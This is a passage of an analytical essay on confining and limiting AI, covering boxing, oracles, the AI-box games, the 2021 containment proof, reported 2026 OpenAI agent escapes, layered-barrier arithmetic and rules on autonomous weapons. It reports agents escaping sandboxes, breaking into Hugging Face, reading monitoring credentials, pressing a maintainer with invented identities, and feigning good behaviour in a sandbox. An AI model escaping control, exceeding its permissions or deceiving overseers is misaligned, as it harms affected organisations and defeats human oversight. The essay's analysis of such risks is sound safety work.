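Chalmers therefore added that information about people must not leak into the virtual world. Developers of language models break this condition from the start by training them on an enormous amount of human writing. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He expected these worlds to fail to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but thought they would first allow a period of fairly safe observation.

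A more modest design is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable problems even with this narrow role. Suppose the water company has an oracle with no connection to the valve. If an engineer asks it whether opening the valve is safe and always follows the answer, the oracle still controls the valve.

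The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested allowing an oracle to answer only yes or no. That would make persuasion much harder, since a hundred such answers carry about as much information as 20 random letters. But it wouldn't protect the engineer from a wrong answer. The company could also ask several oracles the same question and act only if they all agreed, though oracles with similar training may make the same mistake.

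In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling an AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. The limits include boxing, which restricts an AI's contact with the world, and tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it does something dangerous. Most forms of limited actuation would count as boxing. Bostrom thought limits were useful as a temporary or additional measure, but no substitute for giving the AI acceptable goals. He also warned that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behavior in a sandbox is weak evidence that an AI will behave well outside it.

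There is now strong evidence that more capable models find more flaws, at least in complicated computer networks, since GPT-6 Astra compromised an AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to compromise. But a more capable model may still not find a way out, because a very simple barrier may have no flaw that software can exploit. If the water company's valve has a handwheel and no motor, better hacking won't turn it. Defenders can also use a capable model to find and repair flaws before they rely on a barrier.

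### What the AI-box games show

The best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out comes from role-playing games between people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, began them in 2002 to answer people who said that nothing an AI told them could make them release it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They chatted privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

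Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. By his own later account, he then played three more games for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two.

After the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone who wanted to try. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player decides the results of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as genuine. Neither player may reveal what they wrote unless both agree.

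Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret because people who read one would tell themselves they would have resisted. But without transcripts, nobody else can find out why a gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper may have heard a brilliant argument, or he may have wanted the public to take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

If the players reported honestly, the games show that some people who feel certain they can't be persuaded are wrong, and that a human can persuade them by typing for a few hours. This matters for any plan that relies on one person's resolve. The games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in, because there were few of them and Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded.

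The games are also a poor guide to what would happen with a real AI. A gatekeeper who gave in lost $10 or $20. A real gatekeeper would presumably be more careful, because giving in might endanger a great many people. But a real AI might have a real cure to offer, which would make giving in more tempting.

Later games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and rewrote the rules after finding the originals lacking. Another player wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Surprising games are more likely to be written up, so published wins don't give a reliable success rate.

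A real organization can also do things that Yudkowsky's rules forbid. A gatekeeper could end the conversation, ask a colleague, or need a second person's approval. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant but said he didn't have time to run it himself. AISI's July tests, in which no agent escaped, provide one relevant real case. The agent that used invented identities to press a software maintainer was trying to persuade a kind of gatekeeper, who refused.

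### What the 2021 proof rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to settle the question with a mathematical proof that builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can always determine correctly, for every possible computer program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has built a perfect harm checker, which can examine any program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. It then derives a contradiction:

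1. Take any program, called T, that does no harm by itself.
2. Write a second program that runs T and, if T finishes, does something harmful, such as flooding a street.
3. The second program is harmful if T finishes, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Give the second program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.

The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So no perfect harm checker can exist.

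Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that such an AI could run any program on any input. They call an AI containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a perfect harm checker, so they conclude that containment in this sense is impossible.

The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the proof. Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) worried that press coverage would make research on AI safety look pointless. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers only need to understand the particular program they are working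 on. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Researchers have also proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify it for every size. In 2021 they noted that the question was still open for programs with only five internal states, because nobody could prove whether about 40 of them ever stopped. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. But larger cases get harder very quickly. The record six-state program that Alfonseca and colleagues mention takes more than 10^36,534 steps to finish.

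Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control strategy must let every harmless action through. The water company could instead use a checker that blocks any command it can't confirm as safe. That would block some harmless commands, but the theorem doesn't prevent such a checker from catching every harmful one. Similarly, a time limit can stop any program after an hour, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

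In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building this kind of guarantee into the AI itself. They agree that no procedure can check every possible model, but argue that developers could assemble an aligned AI from operations already proved safe. The AI would also have to finish in a finite number of steps. Developers don't build today's language models this way, so the proposal offers little help with the ones companies now connect to the internet.

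A company can confine a program without predicting what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this in their proof when they say that running T can't harm anybody because T is isolated from the outside world. Their theorem is therefore about predicting what a connected program will do, and it gives no reason to think that an isolated one will get out. The water company can check the much smaller program that decides which commands reach the valve, without having to prove anything about the language model. If that smaller program accepts only "open" and "close" within fixed hours, an engineer can test it thoroughly.

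Alfonseca and colleagues concede that their result allows for approximate methods with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They also point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and are right to feel confident in practice. But they question whether that confidence would still be justified for a superintelligence with powerful sensors and a very wide range of tasks. Their doubt is reasonable, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have consequences that are hard to foresee. However, it concerns how large the error would be, which the theorem can't settle.

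### OpenAI's failures in July and September

OpenAI's two containment failures in 2026 are more useful evidence about present systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents got past internet restrictions during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to that month's pause in training.

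*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes the July case as the first publicly disclosed and verified one in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organization's systems by themselves from start to finish. Both cases support the argument against confinement, because the barriers had flaws that their builders missed and the models found. The models did not have to be superintelligent or persuade a gatekeeper.

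According to OpenAI, the July agents were trying to complete the evaluation, which didn't require a desire for freedom. Axios reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. A developer can therefore accidentally train a model to look for ways around obstacles, which makes a capable model more likely to search for flaws.

But OpenAI's staff also missed chances to stop the July agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, roughly a month after a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue. The break-in at Hugging Face followed on July 11. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

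OpenAI tightened its security after July, at what it called great cost and delay to its research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the September failure showed the upgrades were not enough. The automatic shutdown also failed, so the job could keep running for hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

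The September failure did much less damage than the July one, and monitoring caught it quickly. That may be because OpenAI's limits had improved, or because the September agent was not in the middle of a hacking exercise. Two cases aren't enough to tell which. It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from them, because OpenAI hasn't said how many times its barriers held.

### How much imperfect barriers help

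The natural reply to the argument against confinement is that several imperfect barriers can work well together. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a network block and a monitor that shuts down suspicious jobs, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in 1,000 attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose that all three barriers depend on the same password store, and that 5% of the time it has a flaw that lets an agent disable all of them. The chance that everything fails is then

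0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, which is roughly 50 times higher. A fourth barrier that depends on the same password store would lower this only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to about 2.6%. Engineers who count barriers without asking what they have in common can therefore badly overestimate their safety, just as they can with a controller and a safety system that share a fault.

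These figures are invented, but shared weaknesses are a practical problem. Axios reports that during the July incident, agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials may be able to interfere with the system meant to catch it.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has a probability p of getting past every barrier, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

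1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table uses p = 0.001 for the three independent barriers. The last column adds the 5% chance of a shared flaw, assuming that any such flaw remains throughout and that the agent finds it on the first attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure, independent barriers | With a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14% |
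| 1,000 | 63% | 65% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The shared flaw accounts for nearly all the danger when an AI makes only a few attempts, but over thousands of attempts even good independent barriers will probably fail at least once. OpenAI made a similar point about its long-running models, whose persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. An agent can learn from a failed attempt and make a better one, which makes the table too optimistic. The table can also be too pessimistic, because many copies of a model may try the same thing, and if it fails for the first copy, it may fail for the others.

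The table also assumes that nobody responds to failed attempts. Even a weak monitor helps if it stops the agent from trying again. If a monitor detected only one failed attempt in ten, but ended the run whenever it did, an agent would make about ten attempts on average, and its chance of ever getting out would be about 1% instead of 63%.

That benefit disappears if staff simply restart the job. After 100 such runs, the agents would have made about 1,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one escape would be back to about 63%. Staff have to find out what the agent was trying to do and fix any weakness before they start another. OpenAI had a chance to do this in June.

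### Where each side is right

The case for limits is strongest when an AI gets few attempts at a simple barrier. Suppose an attacker sends the water company one invoice a month containing a planted instruction, and each invoice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the company's barriers. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 1.2%, and lower if the company investigates the first suspicious invoice. Limits also work against honest mistakes.

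The argument against confinement is stronger for a model that is good at hacking and runs thousands of times inside a complicated network. To keep the chance of any escape below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would need barriers that fail less than about once in 100,000 attempts. Five independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would roughly meet that target. But if there is a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats every barrier, adding more cannot bring the total below 5%. A developer in this position should expect an occasional escape and limit what an escaped agent could reach.

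Nobody can estimate these numbers with any confidence for a superintelligence. Engineers can measure how often a barrier fails against the models they have, but a much more capable model may find flaws that earlier models could not. Removing a connection or a motor is still safer than guarding it with software, because the AI then has to get a person to put it back. Yudkowsky and Chalmers thought that a superintelligence could persuade someone to do that, and the role-plays are too weak as evidence to confirm this or rule it out. People may also restore the connection for their own reasons.

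## Will people keep the limits in place?

A limit also fails when its owner removes it, which requires no skill from the AI. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters before its July tests, and Google planned from the start to widen the range in which its cooling AI could operate. Both had sensible reasons. Owners see every day how much time and money a limit takes, but the accident it guards against may never happen, so even careful people are tempted to loosen it. Competition adds to the temptation, because a rival without the limit may get more done.

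### Do AIs that act beat AIs that advise?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that an AI confined to giving advice would lose out to one that is allowed to act. He considers a proposal to make AI safe by letting it only make suggestions, leaving people to decide on them and carry them out. He thinks such a system would be worth less than an agent, partly because waiting for people is slow and expensive. He also thinks it would be less intelligent, because an agent can try something, see the result and adjust. An agent can also choose what to look up or test next, while an adviser has to work with whatever people give it.

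The delay alone can be large. Suppose the water company's agent can settle a month's supplier accounts in 60 steps and ten minutes. If a clerk has to approve every step and takes two minutes each time, the job takes two hours and ten minutes, or 13 times as long. Many managers would drop the approvals. If the clerk approves only the three steps that move money, the job takes 16 minutes, and managers have much less reason to drop the approvals.

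Since 2016, AI has mostly moved in the direction Gwern described. The operators of Google's data centers, for example, asked for an AI that could carry out its own recommendations. Developers now sell agents that write software and use websites, and customers have given some of them access to live databases. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, explains that developers build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The page belongs to a campaign against building superhuman AI, but few developers would disagree with it on this.

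Power and water companies still seem to use AI mostly for monitoring and advice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because mistakes in these systems are dangerous.

The claim about intelligence is a weaker reason to remove limits. A language model gets much of its ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action. Developers then train it by trial and reward, often on tasks where it acts, but much of that practice can happen in a sandbox. A water company can therefore buy a model that learned by acting and still give it read-only access.

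There are also many options between an AI that only advises and one that acts freely. Trading firms let programs buy and sell shares without asking anyone, but cap what they can do. Gwern's argument is strongest against limits that make an agent wait for a person, which is unfortunately the safeguard most people want for weapons. It is much weaker against removing a permission the job never required, because the owner loses almost nothing by removing it.

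### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". This wording and most of the dates that follow come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

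In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to agree. Officials also said they might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic refused on February 26.

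Amodei argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He also argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anybody's life, and that the law does not yet adequately address this. He did not object to military use in general or to partly autonomous weapons. His case depends on the idea that a supplier who knows a product's faults may refuse to sell it for a job it would do badly.

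Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. They objected to a private company having any say in military operations. Unlike a company, a government answers to voters and courts. A commander also can't stop mid-battle to check whether the supplier's terms allow what he is about to do. The central point, as Eastman (2026) puts it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

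So the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the bans would have restricted it little at first. But borderline cases would have come up, because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself might count.

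The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law restrains the military only as far as the law does, and the main US rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. But a supplier's contract is not a strong safeguard either. Anthropic's managers are unelected and had already loosened their terms once. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, though it said its agreement ruled out similar uses.

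The government canceled the contract, and on March 3 Hegseth also formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a label for products that could endanger the military's own systems. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The restrictions also cover defense contractors' work for the Pentagon. In the meantime, US forces had gone to war with Iran using Maven, which had Claude built into it.

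Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

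On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed smaller panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

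Anthropic kept its limits throughout, but they apply only to customers who use its models, and the Pentagon has ordered its staff to stop using those models. A supplier's refusal to take part in something doesn't prevent the customer from doing it with another product.

### The military case for speed

Hegseth and President Trump want the armed forces to automate faster. In June, Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

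The argument for speed is clearest in air defense. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The directive concerned the pursuit of counter-drone equipment, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to firing it. If a radar detects a drone two kilometers away, approaching a base at 40 meters a second, the defenders have 50 seconds to respond. If 25 drones arrive together, one operator has two seconds for each, and requiring approval for every shot would mean losing the base.

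Jamming is another military argument against requiring human permission. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive permission, so an army that insists on it may find its drones useless. Commanders also worry that an enemy won't accept the delays that come with waiting for permission.

These are good arguments for particular weapons, but they don't justify removing people from every decision to kill. Two definitions in U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* help separate the cases. "Local defense" means defending a specific area or valuable object for a set period, and a "materiel target" is a military object, never a person. An officer could authorize a gun in advance to shoot down drones over one base for one night. The officer would still decide what the gun may attack, but wouldn't have to decide about each drone in two seconds.

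The definitions also suggest a way to deal with jamming. Gillibrand's bill classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, even if it guides itself for the last part of the flight. Such a drone can lose its link to the operator and still complete an attack that a person chose. A drone that has to search for new targets after it loses contact remains a hard case.

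Speed is a much weaker argument for automating target lists. Nothing about the school in Minab required a decision within seconds. Faster planning can help win a war, but waiting another ten minutes for reviewers to check a fixed building is seldom as dangerous as waiting during a drone attack. If both sides automate, each loses much of the advantage it hoped for, and their systems may start reacting to each other before anyone can intervene.

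### Rules for the US military

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither requires a person to approve each strike nor bans fully autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The department enforces the directive itself, so an outsider would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or an investigation after an accident.

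Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive's key phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive also binds the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon keeps it. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it.

Congress could make the rule harder to change by putting it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added such wording to its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, the draft would require that:

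- operators can supervise a weapon and stop it
- the weapon has a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses

The records would matter most if something went wrong. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could see what the system recommended and why, without relying on officials' memories. However, the draft would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

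The bill would also prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). These are close to the two limits Anthropic had insisted on. But the Senate draft still requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so a military that wanted to remove people from most decisions could argue that little was appropriate. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

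The looser House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to the department. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate committee's wording had not become law, since a later House text dated December 8 was still a bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

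Gillibrand's separate bill would require more disclosure. A senior official would have to give written approval for each high-consequence use of AI, including software that only recommends targets. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress 15 days before it first deployed a new category of such systems, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. A named person would need the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system. The word "practical" matters because an officer may have the right to halt a weapon but not the time or information to do so. AI suppliers would also have to report worrying behavior by their models, including unauthorized actions, within seven days.

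### Nuclear weapons

The United States already has a law on AI in nuclear command. Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that humans keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, while allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by the advocacy group Encode, calls it the first US law on the subject. Encode helped write the provision, so it has a reason to emphasize its importance.

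A statement of policy is weaker than a ban. The Senate's 2027 draft would add a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing the targets, but Gillibrand's bill would. Congress can question officials about compliance with either rule, but much of the evidence they would need to show is secret.

Neither rule deals fully with early warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A leader with only minutes to respond to an AI's warning would formally make the decision, but the warning might largely determine it.

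Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use. The United States, Britain and France did so together in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle for the United States and China. These are political promises, not treaties, and inspectors can't check them because nuclear command systems are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The promises may still hold fairly well, since few leaders would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The temptation to give AI more control is greater for warning systems and conventional weapons.

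### Talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to two more years of talks. They are to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block what the rest have agreed. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the proposal failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement",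 and it does at least keep a binding agreement possible.

The countries that want binding rules could write a treaty outside the convention, so that no country could veto it. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and the ones building the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Breaches would also be difficult to detect. The same drone may be able to fly with or without human approval, and an inspector examining it after an attack might not be able to tell which mode its operator had used. The targeting records that the Senate committee wants would help, if a government were willing to share them.

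### Power, water and civilian stop controls

European law is stricter about civilian infrastructure. The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must design it so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it safely. The company that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it. These duties do not cover military systems.

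They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. The delay gives regulators and companies time to settle the technical standards. It also lets operators install AI without this duty for more than another year, and the act generally exempts a system already on the market unless its design later changes significantly.

The definition may also miss indirect control. An AI that keeps the water company's pressure within safe bounds would probably count as a safety component, but an agent that can open the valve only by editing the maintenance schedule might not.

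The United States has no comparable federal duty, and public support for a guaranteed off switch has not yet led to a state law requiring one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Encode helped develop. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that California passed a year later requires developers to report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) covers AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it mainly requires the operator to write a risk management policy.

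| Rule or proposal | Who must follow it | What it requires | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (rewrite ordered in June 2026) | US Defense Department | Weapons allow "appropriate" human judgment | Internal reviews, leaks |
| Defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | US nuclear command | Humans make the final decision on nuclear use | Questions from Congress, mostly in secret |
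| Senate committee draft for 2027 (not law) | US Defense Department | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; human judgment in lethal force | Targeting records, incident reports |
| Statements by nuclear-armed states | Seven governments, by their own promise | Humans control nuclear use | No inspections |
| Geneva talks | Nobody yet | Further talks until 2028 | No means yet |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Makers and users of high-risk civilian AI | People can oversee and stop the system | System logs, reports to regulators |
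| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nobody | Developers could shut down their largest models | Audits, incident reports |

The EU's rule has the strongest enforcement in the table. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, and breaking the oversight duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maker must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, but OpenAI took about two months to find out that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. A regulator may also never hear about an operator who leaves the stop control in place but tells staff not to use it.
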